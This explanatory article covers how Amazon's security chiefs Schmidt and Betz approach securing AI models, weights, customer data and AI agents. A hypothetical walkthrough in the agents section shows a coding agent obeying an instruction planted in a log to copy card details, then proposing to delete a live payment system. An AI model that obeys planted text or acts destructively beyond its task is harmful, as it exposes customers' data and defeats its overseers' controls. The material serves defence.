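# Amazon security chiefs Steve Schmidt and Chris Betz on securing generative AI

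## Who are Steve Schmidt and Chris Betz, and what has each been responsible for?

Steve Schmidt is Amazon's chief security officer (CSO). Chris Betz was chief information security officer (CISO) of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, from August 2023 to June 2025, and now holds the same post at a rival, Google Cloud. Both have spoken at length about how to secure generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or computer code, and about what attackers can do with it. Schmidt still held his job in early December 2026, according to Knight's *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (2026). Betz spoke to Zorz as Google Cloud's CISO on 24 November in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (2026).

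AWS rents out computers, storage and AI models over the internet, so that a bank or a hospital does not have to run its own data centre. Most of Amazon's other businesses are also AWS customers. AWS's security chief matters to advanced AI because many leading models run on cloud machines, where an intruder might read customers' data or copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it). In its first-quarter 2026 results, for instance, Amazon announced that AWS was offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws. Its developer, Anthropic, restricts access to it.

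A CISO is the executive responsible for the digital security of one company or business. Schmidt's title leaves out the word "information" because he is responsible for the security of buildings and people as well as networks, across all of Amazon. AWS's security chiefs make many of their public statements at two yearly AWS conferences, re:Inforce, which is about security, and re:Invent, which covers all AWS products.

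### Schmidt's career

Schmidt came to Amazon from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), where he was a section chief, according to MacLellan (2023), in *Think like a hacker and play the long game*. He worked on counterintelligence there, and he still sorts hackers by the categories he used for spies. On a panel with Betz at re:Invent 2024, transcribed in AWS's *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025), he listed the traditional motives for espionage as money, ideology, coercion and ego. He said ransomware gangs want money, state hackers act from ideology, and amateurs who knock websites offline do it for ego. He thinks about Amazon's own employees in a similar way. He says they mean well, but some get into money trouble and some have a bad day.

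Schmidt was CISO of AWS from 2010 to 2022 and started its security programme, according to HumanX's speaker biography, *Steve Schmidt*. MacLellan says he was AWS CISO for 15 years, which does not fit those dates. The most likely explanation is that the figure covers his whole time at Amazon, since Schmidt said in early 2025 that he had been there about 16 years.

Andy Jassy, who had founded AWS and run it from the start, became chief executive of all of Amazon in 2021 and soon afterwards asked Schmidt to take on security for the whole company as CSO. In AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), an interview with an AWS colleague, Schmidt attributed this to Jassy's experience at AWS, a business that he said cannot exist without good security. He said Jassy wanted the rest of Amazon to have the same attitude, and wanted one person to oversee that every day.

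Schmidt thinks one person should be responsible for both physical and digital security. Spies once walked into buildings and copied documents. Then companies put their documents online, and breaking in remotely became easier. As companies have got better at stopping remote attacks, he argues, adversaries have gone back to using people, for example by getting someone hired. If the physical and digital security teams don't talk to each other, the network team may not find out that an intruder got into a cupboard full of network switches, which is much more serious for them than an intruder in the lobby.

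Schmidt's teams cover information security, physical security, security engineering and regulatory programmes. The businesses they protect include AWS, the online stores, Whole Foods supermarkets, Prime Video and a satellite project. Some work, such as checking whether a computer has the latest security fixes, is much the same in a grocery shop as in a satellite factory. Schmidt centralises this work, partly to save money. He reckons a company needs about seven engineers to keep one on call around the clock, and it makes little sense for each business to hire its own seven. He fits other protections to each business, since losing one item of groceries costs almost nothing and losing a satellite costs a great deal. He told MacLellan that he no longer works on day-to-day defence and plans three to five years ahead.

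### Betz's career

Betz began in the US Air Force and then did intelligence and security work at the US National Security Agency. He later held senior security posts at Microsoft, Apple and the telecoms company CenturyLink, and became CISO of the bank Capital One, as Poireault recounts in *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (2026). Capital One was an AWS customer, and in a profile AWS published after hiring him, Betz said he knew from that job what it was like to depend on a partner for much of one's security.

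Betz became CISO of AWS in August 2023, a narrower role than Schmidt's. He ran AWS's security teams, set its security policies, and was responsible for keeping both in line with the company's business goals. He also spent much of his time with customers, explaining which protections AWS already provided and which they had to set up themselves.

Betz joined Google in 2025 as vice president of infrastructure security. He became CISO of Google Cloud in mid-2026, but told Poireault that this was "simply a title change", because he had already led the Google Cloud CISO team for a year. He is responsible for the security of Google Cloud and its underlying infrastructure, and he also leads the office that advises its customers. In October 2026, for example, Betz and Popa (2026) published *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, which told customers how to protect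 themselves against two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites.

Neither Betz nor Amazon appears to have given a public reason for his leaving. He told Poireault he was drawn to the new job because he likes work that makes a difference on a global scale, and because Google Cloud sits beside a laboratory that builds some of the most advanced AI models. His remarks don't show whether there was a dispute at Amazon, so there is no basis for reading his departure as a comment on how AWS secures AI.

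### The CISOs of AWS

Four people have held the AWS post since 2010. CJ Moses, who followed Schmidt, had investigated computer crime for the Air Force and then worked for the FBI. The FBI wanted more computing power and spent months discussing AWS's new rental service with the company. Moses left the FBI in 2007 to help build what it had asked for, according to IT Brew's *Amazon CISO's amazing career journey*.

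Years later Moses served briefly as temporary CISO of Amazon's retail business. By then Amazon had realised that its security organisations worked differently from one another, and he drew up the framework for a common way of working. The reorganisation that followed made him CISO of AWS and created CISO posts for the stores and retail business. He must have held the AWS job between Schmidt's promotion in 2022 and Betz's arrival in August 2023. He is now CISO of all of Amazon and oversees the CISOs of its separate businesses, so the company has both a CSO and a company-wide CISO.

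Amy Herzog replaced Betz, as Targett (2025) reported on 4 June 2025 in *Amy Herzog takes on AWS CISO role*. Later that month she gave a keynote at re:Inforce in Philadelphia. She had previously been CISO for Amazon's artificial general intelligence, advertising, devices, and media and entertainment units, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce*. Betz is the only one of Schmidt's three successors at AWS who came from outside Amazon.

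The CISO protects AWS itself, while a different executive, Chet Kapoor, is in charge of the security products that AWS sells. AWS hired Kapoor, a former chief executive of the database company DataStax, in 2025 as vice president of security services and observability (tools that let customers see what their systems are doing). CRN covered the hiring in *AWS Hires Former DataStax CEO, Google VP To Boost AI Security*. Kapoor reports to Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS. Launches of AI security products belong to the product side of the company, even if Schmidt or the CISO talks about them on stage.

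### How Amazon governs security

The CISO of AWS works for Amazon's CSO. According to *Item 1C. Cybersecurity* in Amazon's annual report for 2025, the CISOs of the company's businesses report to the CSO, who reports directly to the chief executive. Schmidt described the same arrangement in early 2025 and named Betz as one of those CISOs. So Schmidt was Betz's boss for nearly two years. When they agreed in public during that time, as they did throughout the 2024 panel, they were giving one company's position rather than two independent opinions.

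On that panel they explained how often Amazon's top executives review security. Betz met weekly with the chief executive of AWS, because threats there change so fast. The head of the stores business held reviews less often, perhaps monthly, and Jassy held a meeting on security alone every quarter. Each of Jassy's reviews covered the same measurements every time, followby a changing section called "current events", which might compare what Russian and Chinese hackers were doing or describe a new method of attack. Betz added that the chief executives' leadership teams also attended these conversations, so that security was not discussed only between the CISO and the chief executive.

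Schmidt seems to value the common measurements most. Every business reports the same figures, calculated the same way, and the reports rank leaders against their peers. Amazon's executives are competitive, he said, so nobody wants to be at the bottom. He also runs a monthly company-wide review of how well each business finds and fixes known flaws in its software. Betz had found that rivalry also worked inside AWS, though he put more weight on measurements specific to his own business, which he called "risk-intolerant". Their account of how to get busy managers to pay attention is plausible, but they designed the system, and neither gave any figures to show that the ranking has made Amazon safer.

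AWS trains engineers inside its product teams as "security guardians", who raise problems early in a product's design. Each new AWS feature must also pass a security review before launch. Schmidt said these reviews take thousands of security engineers, and that Amazon's other businesses had not been able to afford to do the same.

Amazon's board has a committee just for security, which many companies leave to the audit committee. Schmidt said in 2024 that the committee had three members, who received a quarterly report and chose which parts of Amazon to examine each time. He tries to keep technical language out of these reports. He said directors can act on the news that an adversary could probably reach a certain kind of customer information within 60 days, but a software flaw's severity score means nothing to them. AWS also has its own board, which Betz said looked closely at security every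 quarter.

The company's filings confirm the outline and add detail. The proxy statement that Amazon (2026) sent to shareholders in April describes a Security Committee of independent directors, which hears from the CSO, oversees the board's response to serious incidents, and reports to the full board at least once a year. The committee met twice in 2025, while the audit committee met six times. Two meetings are compatible with a quarterly written report, but they suggest a lighter routine than Schmidt's description of the three directors as "focused solely on security". The proxy statement also assigns responsible AI development and AI governance to the committee that nominates directors. The Security Committee would therefore handle an AI model that leaks customer data, but the question of whether Amazon should build such a model would probably go elsewhere.

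Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, told Amazon in April 2026 that he would not stand again for its board. On 8 September Amazon elected Kevin Mandia, who founded the breach-investigation firm Mandiant, to the board, partly because, it said, threats were evolving quickly alongside advances in AI. Mandia now runs Armadin, a startup that tests corporate networks' defences by using AI to attack them, as Bishop noted in *Amazon's new board member is a cybersecurity founder* (2026).

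### Where their statements come from

Much of the record is Amazon's own account of itself. An AWS vice president moderated the 2024 panel, an AWS director interviewed Schmidt in early 2025, and AWS's security publicist conducted the profile of Betz. Knight's article draws on a broadcast that theCUBE, a video studio, made at an AWS conference, and it carries a disclosure notice. These sources are good evidence of what each man said, but much weaker evidence that it is true. The filings deserve more trust on who reports to whom, because a company can face legal action for misleading its shareholders. There are fewer independent interviews, such as those by MacLellan, Poireault and Zorz, and even in these the executives mostly describe their own work. The setting does affect what comes up. When Schmidt told his AWS interviewer that he shows the board attacks on other companies and explains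 why Amazon was not affected, the interviewer next asked what advice he had for other security chiefs. MacLellan told her readers that critics had faulted Amazon in recent years for protecting customer data badly, and that in 2021 criminals had got in by bribing an employee.

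## How do they say AI models, their weights and customer data should be protected?

### Why someone would steal a model's weights

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. This takes an enormous amount of computing for a leading model, but copying the finished weights is no harder than copying any other very large file.

A thief could then use the model without the safeguards the developer runs alongside it. When AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it explained that an older model answers instead if a customer sends Fable a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without those limits, and only a small group of vetted customers can use it. Someone who stole Fable's weights would presumably have something much closer to Mythos.

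An outside hacker or one of the developer's own employees might steal a model's weights. *Security*, a talk on the subject, mentions that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops. On a cloud, the thief could also be another customer whose work runs on the same server, or someone on the cloud company's staff. NVIDIA calls theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for companies that provide models, though it has a reason to stress this risk because it sells technology to prevent it.

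The worry is easy to understand in Amazon's case because the company develops its own models and also sells access to its rivals' models through Bedrock, an AWS service. It has invested $13 billion in one rival, Anthropic, and may add up to $20 billion more, according to 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS within ten years. Amazon would lose a lot if anyone stole Claude, but Anthropic still has to trust a competitor's data centres.

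Neither Schmidt nor Betz appears to have publicly mentioned model weights. Betz came closest when he talked about protecting "AI data", a term AWS uses for both weights and the data a model processes, as AWSInsider (2024) reported. Amazon as a company has made more specific statements about weights.

### The re:Inforce 2024 keynote

Betz led the keynote at re:Inforce in Philadelphia in June 2024. Schmidt came on after an hour and spoke for just under 15 minutes, going by the chapter times AWS (2024) lists for the recording.

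Betz's main example of hardware security was Graviton4, a processor that AWS designed, according to TechTarget's *AWS touts security culture, AI protections at re:Inforce 2024* (2024). It encrypts everything that passes over its fast connections to memory and other devices, so someone who taps the wiring can't read the data. It also checks where a program jumps to, because attackers can hijack a program by making it jump between pieces of its own code in an unintended order. Graviton4 gives each stream of instructions its own core, because when two streams share one, as they can on many processors, one stream can sometimes pick up traces of the other's secrets.

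Schmidt's advice was more about how a company should organise itself. According to Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024), he said that "security fundamentals are evergreen" and that teams with those basic skills can adopt new technology faster without losing control of the risks.

Schmidt sorted uses of generative AI into five kinds: public chatbots used by staff, purchased software with AI features, applications built on somebody else's model, somebody else's model adjusted with the company's own data, and models the company trains from scratch. A company that builds more of the system itself has more of it to secure. In every case, he wanted companies to know what data they have, where they keep it, who has access and for what purpose. He also wanted clear boundaries around the documents that an application looks up to help a model answer. Without them, an assistant that can read the payroll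 might reveal it to anyone who asks.

Schmidt then gave four pieces of advice from Amazon's own experience:

- Write security standards for handling confidential data, models and prompts, so that teams have them from the start.
- Give teams a guide to threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack an application.
- Put security tests and tools in one shared place, so that teams can learn from each other.
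- Give AI applications their own security reviews, and keep repeating them.

He explained the last point by saying that "in AI, the model is the code" and that its responses change as people use it, so the reviews are never finished. This is a little imprecise, since a model's weights normally stay the same until the developer updates them. But a review done at launch does go out of date, because new documents, users and model versions can all change what an application does.

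In an interview that week with GeekWire (2024), Schmidt suggested that companies adopting AI ask three questions. Where is our data? What happens to a user's query and any attached file? Are the model's answers accurate enough? People often overlook the second. They may worry about training data and forget that a provider could also learn from their queries and their reactions to the answers.

### Knowing where the AI is

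A security team can't easily answer Schmidt's questions about applications it has never heard of. On the re:Invent panel six months later, he said the first thing he asks customers is how many generative AI applications they have. Most say they counted last month or last quarter, and he tells them their developers are moving much faster than that.

Amazon built a system that logs every call a developer makes to a generative AI model, whether from a company laptop or from a machine that runs Amazon's services. The security teams that review applications get this information. The first count Schmidt's staff reported to Jassy was more than 1,000 generative AI applications in use or development. In AWS's transcript, Schmidt describes a shocked reaction. Schmidt was pleased that developers were so keen, but the number was rising quickly and his teams had to work hard to keep up.

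He told the audience to ask how long their security team takes to find out about a new AI application. He also wanted them to ask how quickly they could update their guardrails (the rules and filters around a model), because people keep finding new ways to make models misbehave.

Counting applications first makes sense, since nobody can review an application they don't know exists. But the figure of 1,000 is imprecise, because Schmidt did not say exactly when his teams made the count, what qualified as an application or how many of the applications handled customers' data. The logs would also miss an employee who pastes a document into a chatbot on their own phone. A survey by AWS and IBM, which both sell security services, suggests that many companies were behind. AWS's *The art of possible* (2024) reports that 82% of business leaders considered secure and trustworthy AI essential, but only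 24% were actively securing their generative AI models.

### How the Nitro System works

To explain how AWS protects AI data, Betz pointed mainly to the Nitro System, AWS's own hardware and software for isolating each customer's work from other customers and from AWS staff.

A cloud company usually divides a server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and may belong to different customers. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In older designs, the hypervisor shared the main processor with the customers' work, and administrators could log in to the server to fix things. AWS moved nearly all of the hypervisor's work onto separate hardware. Betz said in a 2025 CRN interview, *AWS CISO On Cybersecurity 'Baked Into' Chips, Security Services And Marketplace*, that this gave customers the full power of the processor. The engineers then realised they could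 also lock AWS itself out of customers' data.

To do this, he said, they encrypted data as it moves between the processor and storage, memory and the network. The processor can only work on data that is readable inside the virtual machine, so AWS also gave its staff no way to log in to that environment. Staff manage the servers through automated commands that don't expose customers' data, so a bribed administrator would have no command that could copy it. Betz told CRN that a customer's workload is "never accessible by AWS".

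Betz's claim is very strong, but it has some outside support. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims about it, according to a presentation by AWS (2026). A design review can't rule out mistakes in software that AWS writes later. AWS has also written the restrictions on its staff into its service terms, so customers can hold it to them.

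A model's owner may also need protection from the people using the model. In AWS's medical AI example, a hospital doesn't want to expose patients' data to the developer, and the developer doesn't want the hospital to copy its model. AWS's solution is a Nitro Enclave, a sealed compartment with no outside network connection, which even the customer's administrators can't log in to. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them. When the enclave starts, it produces a signed record of the software running inside it, a step called attestation. A key service releases the decryption key only if this record meets the developer's rules. The enclave can then decrypt the weights and run the model.

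In 2024, enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, while large models need graphics processors (GPUs) or other chips designed for AI. Betz acknowledged this serious limitation in the keynote and announced a plan to let customers decrypt sensitive AI data on those chips too, out of reach of their own staff. Larry Carvalho, an independent analyst, told TechTarget that AWS had the right strategy but could have done even more. In 2025, AWS largely followed through by launching attestation for whole virtual machines, which protects models and data on GPUs and AI chips, according to that year's re:Invent session *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*.

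By then, Betz told CRN, his team was also examining the security features of Trainium2 and Trainium3, AWS's own AI chips, and how engineers had designed them. AWS also rents out Intel and AMD processors, whose design it doesn't control, but Betz said Nitro keeps AWS out whichever processor a customer chooses. He said one reason AWS doesn't report its security sales separately is that security is "baked into everything that you're touching".

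AWS has since tried to prove mathematically that one part of Nitro, the *Nitro Isolation Engine*, works. The engine is a small program beneath the hypervisor that separates customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor and from each other. Betz had argued for this approach, called automated reasoning, at the 2024 keynote because a proof can cover every input, while testers can try only some. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor were the first in a major public cloud to use a hypervisor with proven isolation. AWS still plans to extend the proofs to more of the engine and to let outsiders inspect them. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so the proof doesn't necessarily apply to the servers that run the largest AI models.

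### What Nitro doesn't stop

None of this helps much if an intruder logs in as the customer, because AWS's machines will then decrypt the data for the intruder too. In 2024, for example, hackers targeted customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. TechTarget noted that most of those customers weren't using a second login check on top of their passwords.

Betz warned CRN about root credentials, which give complete control of an AWS account, and said putting them in the wrong place could have "a really big impact". A large company might have hundreds of accounts, each with its own root credentials to guard. AWS had just made it possible to do without root credentials and issue a temporary credential with limited powers on the rare occasions when someone needs one. Betz also promoted a single setting that keeps a customer's private network off the public internet, so a developer can't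 expose it by mistake.

An enclave makes weights harder to steal because an administrator's password is not enough to get in. An intruder who could change the rules for releasing the decryption key might still succeed. Nitro also doesn't control the model's output to authorized users, who might get it to reveal another person's records or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. To deal with those risks, companies need the limits and reviews that Schmidt recommended.

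### Hosting other companies' models

In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* described Mantle, a new system for running models on Bedrock that uses the Nitro approach. Mantle has no login tools, it accepts only software updates with a valid signature, and the parts that handle weights rely on attestation. AWS said that no operator, "whether from AWS, the customer, or a model provider", could access customers' data.

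AWS now makes an important exception for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos-class models on Bedrock. Before using them, customers must agree to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic for safety review, for up to 30 days. There is good reason to look for misuse of such capable models, but a customer who chose Bedrock to keep its data from model developers must give up that protection or pick another model.

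In mid-2026 Amy Herzog, who succeeded Betz at AWS, wrote in the AWS post *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle offered "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". Most of the post is about misuse. AWS testers had helped Anthropic improve Fable 5's guardrails, and Herzog thought the most important aim was to stop adversaries from using such models to search for deep software flaws.

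### Amazon's commitments as a company

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Amazon gave more detail in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That version appears to be current, although Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year.

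The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make weapons of mass destruction, helping a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new software flaws, and fully automating AI research. Amazon promises not to release a model with any of these abilities without adequate safeguards. Testers must report their results to Schmidt, the chief security officer, along with the head of the development team and the lawyers, which gives him a formal role in decisions about Amazon's most dangerous models.

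Amazon also says it protects its own weights by training and running its models on Nitro-based machines and encrypting the weights, including the copies it saves during training. To get access, engineers must belong to the right permission group and use a company-managed computer and a physical security key. Amazon watches for unusual access by employees and requires two people to approve some sensitive operations. Weights sometimes leave the main storage as temporary local copies, which Amazon also encrypts.

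These are sensible controls, but Amazon doesn't say how capable an attacker they should be able to stop. In a 2024 report on securing weights for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed security levels based on attackers' capabilities, from amateurs to the most capable states. Amazon's main promise also concerns a model's release, and a spy could steal the model before then. This may soon matter more, because Amazon was cutting back several Nova models in July 2026 to focus on a new frontier model, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

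In September 2026, just after the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, Amazon said models should be released only when they are ready and safe to use, but did not support a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," a spokesperson said. In November, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

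## How do they say AI agents should be kept secure?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as changing a database or sending money. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone notices.

### Acting within the user's rights

Schmidt said it was a challenge to make sure an agent acts "within the context of the person who's asking it", according to AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025). He was speaking in June 2025 at a public conversation in Washington with Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer. In a government office, one analyst may have clearance to read a file while a colleague doesn't. An agent that works for both must be able to open the file for the analyst but refuse to open it for the colleague.

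Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before AI agents. They call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer rights than the program can get it to use its rights on their behalf. Agents are easier to misuse this way because they follow instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can hide in an email or web page that the agent reads.

Schmidt also wanted companies to be able to prove to regulators what their agents did. He warned that AI models are "nondeterministic", meaning that a model asked the same question 100 times won't give the same answer every time. An agent that behaved well in testing may therefore behave differently at work. He wanted a skilled person to confirm that an action was right before the AI took it.

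### Schmidt's programme for agents

By the spring of 2026 Schmidt had a more detailed plan. He spoke on 8 April at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, in a session the organisers billed as *How Amazon Is Keeping Humans in Control of AI Security* (2026). In May, the news site TechCrunch released his conversation there with its reporter Rebecca Bellan as a podcast, *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on why your AI agents are your biggest security risk* (2026). The fullest written accounts of the conversation are two AI-generated summaries, Recall's *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on AI agents gone rogue* (2026) and an unsigned one with the same title as the podcast. They agree on the main points, but neither is a transcript, so they are weak evidence for his exact words.

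Schmidt's top priority was to find out which agents a company has, as it had been with AI applications in 2024. Employees install coding agents to make their work easier, and an agent on a laptop may be able to read everything stored there. Software that lists the programs on employees' computers can find many of these agents.

He then wanted companies to isolate every agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a closed-off space on a computer where a program can use only the files and connections it has been given. An agent that goes wrong inside one can do much less damage than one with access to the whole laptop.

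Each agent also needs its own identity. If an agent uses an employee's login, the company can't tell from its records whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. Amazon built a system that gives the agent an identity and attaches the identity of the person who called it to everything the agent does. An investigator can then see which employee caused which agent to fetch a particular document.

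Schmidt wanted a person to approve the most sensitive actions by touching a hardware token, a small physical device that proves someone is present. He also advised companies to label their sensitive data from the start, because adding labels years later is hard. Without labels, companies would find it difficult to write a rule that keeps agents away from customers' records.

### One request, step by step

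Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's payment page has become slow. The agent is on the company's list and runs in a container on her laptop. To use anything outside the container, it has to ask for a credential, which works like a temporary pass.

1. The agent asks to read the payment page's error log. Its request carries both its own identity and the engineer's.
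2. A separate model, which Schmidt calls a judge, considers who is asking and what the task is. It approves the request, and the agent gets a credential that works only for this one action. The company records all of this.
3. An attacker has planted a sentence in the log, telling any AI that reads it to copy the customers' card details. The agent obeys and asks for access to the card database. The judge refuses, because a slow page is no reason to read card numbers.
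4. The agent then proposes to delete the live payment system and rebuild it. This could take the shop offline, so a control outside the container blocks the change until a person approves it with a token.

The control in the last step has to be outside the container because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask for permission. Amazon already had a suitable system, Midway, which had protected sensitive changes by human engineers for 12 to 14 years. Schmidt also described a rule that two people must agree before such a change goes ahead. Recall treats this rule as separate from the token check, but the unsigned summary combines the two, so it is unclear whether Amazon always requires both.

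Isolation and single-use credentials are the strongest parts of this design because they limit the damage even if an attacker has completely fooled the agent. The judge is less dependable because it is also an AI model. Schmidt's warning about nondeterminism applies to it too, so it might approve a request it refused a minute earlier. An attacker could also write the planted sentence to fool both models. The token isn't vulnerable to planted text, but it only proves that a person touched it, and a busy engineer might do so without reading the request.

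Schmidt added that companies should protect the instructions and settings that restrict an agent. An attacker who can quietly change them doesn't need to trick the agent.

AWS has started to offer customers some of the same protections. At re:Invent in December 2026, it previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. An AWS manager explained in RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) that the company's access controls could already distinguish a person's actions from those of their agent. He also recommended giving agents isolated AWS accounts.

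### AWS Greenlight

The biggest announcement about agents at that conference was AWS Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's actions against a company's rules. Wheatley (2026) explained in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many companies have a person review an agent's critical decisions, but this leaves the agent constantly waiting for someone.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued for the service by saying that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (2026). The calculation, 0.999 to the power of 1,000, gives about 37%. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the whole task. Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the real chance of success could be a good deal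 higher.

AWS Greenlight starts by blocking every tool and network connection, and the company using it then chooses which to allow. A language model drafts more detailed rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of what the agent has done before. Greenlight checks the draft for rules that contradict each other and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before approving a new rule, staff can see which past actions it would have blocked, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A checkpoint outside the agent then compares each action with the approved rules and stops any that break them.

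The checking uses automated reasoning, the mathematical method that AWS also applied to its Nitro hardware. AWS has used this method for years to tell customers who can reach their stored files. Schmidt said at re:Invent that customers care most about rules for their data. He told Knight that proving whether anyone can reach a piece of data in a large system is "actually really hard".

AWS (亚马逊云科技 in Chinese) advertised Greenlight as the first service of its kind, but part of it is older. An earlier AWS product already checked agents' actions from outside the agent, and Microsoft released a free tool for this in April 2026. Dickson, a commentator, made this point in *AWS推出Greenlight*, an article on the Chinese technology site 电脑商情在线, and thought the real advance was that Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could use its tools. Greenlight can also apply rules that depend on what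 the agent has already done during a task.

### What a proof can show

A small example makes the method clearer. Suppose a company wants to keep its payroll away from a customer support agent, and has set these permissions:

- The agent may read customers' orders, start a reporting program and open the reports folder.
- The reporting program may read orders and payroll, and may save files in the reports folder.

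An AI agent that can't open the payroll directly may still be able to start a reporting program that can copy the payroll into a folder the agent can open. A person checking these permissions one at a time could easily miss the danger, because each looks harmless by itself. According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Greenlight looks for combinations like this.

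The company could stop the reporting program from reading the payroll. To check that this works, it would list everything the agent can reach directly, which is the orders, the program and the folder, and then add whatever those things can reach. The program can now reach only the orders and the folder, which are already on the list, so the list is complete. The payroll isn't on it, which proves that no permitted series of steps, however long, can take the agent there.

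Betz argued for automated reasoning in 2024 because it can cover cases that testing can't. Just 40 on-or-off settings have more than a trillion combinations, far too many to test one by one.

The proof doesn't show that a permitted action is wise. Suppose the support agent may also give refunds, and Greenlight guarantees that none exceeds $100. The agent could still give $100 to each of 10,000 customers who had only asked when their parcel would arrive, which would cost the company $1 million without breaking the rule. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate the problem and add a limit on total refunds.

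Some instructions are also too vague to turn into a rule. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, told 电脑商情在线 that a finance team can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. He also asked what Greenlight does when an agent tries something that nobody has written a rule about. Blocking unapproved tools by default is a partial answer, because an agent could still use an approved tool in an unexpected way.

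In *Prove It, Part 2*, a June 2026 article for AWS, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues promised "full coverage" from this kind of checking. That is true only of the rules and facts that the company supplies. Dickson gave examples of what can go wrong. If an identity check wrongly reports that a customer is genuine, Greenlight's proof relies on the wrong answer. A rule that names a value with one spelling won't catch a different spelling. A proof about one route into a system doesn't cover a route that nobody listed. He praised AWS for documenting these limits openly, but warned that mathematics can't show that a company has chosen the right rules.

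Greenlight therefore doesn't solve the problem in Garman's arithmetic. An agent can follow every rule and still book a flight for the wrong day, and when Greenlight stops an agent, the task remains unfinished. The service is mainly useful for ruling out particular disasters, such as support staff's agents reading the payroll. It was still in preview in December 2026, and several of the companies AWS named, including Delta Air Lines, were only planning to use it.

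### When does a person have to approve?

Schmidt seems to have become less strict about human approval. In June 2025 he distinguished between asking an AI a question and letting it act. If it was going to act, he said, "There has to be that skilled person" to approve. At HumanX ten months later, he wanted approval for sensitive changes and especially high-impact actions. In December 2026 he said Amazon's staff still approve defensive measures that could be intrusive, while its security engineers spend more time directing automated systems.

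Schmidt wanted a person involved because a model, unlike a fixed rule, may give different answers to the same question. If a company has decided to block every connection from a known attacker's computer, there is little reason for someone to approve each block, but there is good reason to ask someone when a model suggests shutting down a customer's server.

But an agent often makes its own choice among actions that the rules allow. For example, a fixed rule sets the maximum for the support agent's refunds, but an unpredictable model decides who gets them. Schmidt's 2025 statement would require a person to approve each refund, while his 2026 programme would probably allow small ones without approval. He seems to have changed his position, but the change may be smaller than it looks, because AWS published only excerpts from the 2025 conversation and he was using government secrets as his example.

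The later position is more practical. Schmidt said in the same 2025 conversation that the industry can't hire enough skilled security staff, so there aren't enough people to approve every action. He also told leaders to ask "Why can't AI do this?" when staff bring them a decision, advice that is hard to reconcile with having a person check every action. Bellamkonda pointed out that people who approve one action after another eventually miss things. They have more time to think about each action if they see only the few that matter most.

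Schmidt expects them to use that time to challenge the AI's conclusions, asking whether a result is correct and how they could prove it, according to Mercer (2026), in *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*. A company still has to decide beforehand which actions are serious enough to need approval. It could get this wrong, particularly if an attacker can do serious harm through a series of small actions.

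### Betz on reversing decisions

Betz, by then Google Cloud's CISO, took a different approach when he spoke to Zorz in November 2026. He said the security industry had long assumed that people would approve every defensive action, and that this assumption was "failing in real time" because automated attacks move through a network in minutes. He thinks human reaction time is now too slow to be the basis of a defence.

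He wanted AI agents to investigate alerts and respond to attacks, with people checking the results. A person should be able to understand any defensive decision within 60 seconds and reverse it within 30. Junior analysts, who now spend much of their time sorting through alerts, would instead decide how much risk to accept and check the agents' work. Before deploying agents, staff would attack them in tests to see how they behave under pressure. Above all, he wanted companies to be able to trace, audit and reverse everything an agent does.

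Letting an agent act without prior approval suits many defensive actions. If it wrongly blocks an employee's account or cuts a laptop off from the network, someone can restore access quickly, and the mistake may do less harm than waiting for approval during a real attack. This approach works badly for actions that may be impossible to undo. A company can't restore a deleted database without a backup, and it can't make a leaked document secret again after outsiders have read it.

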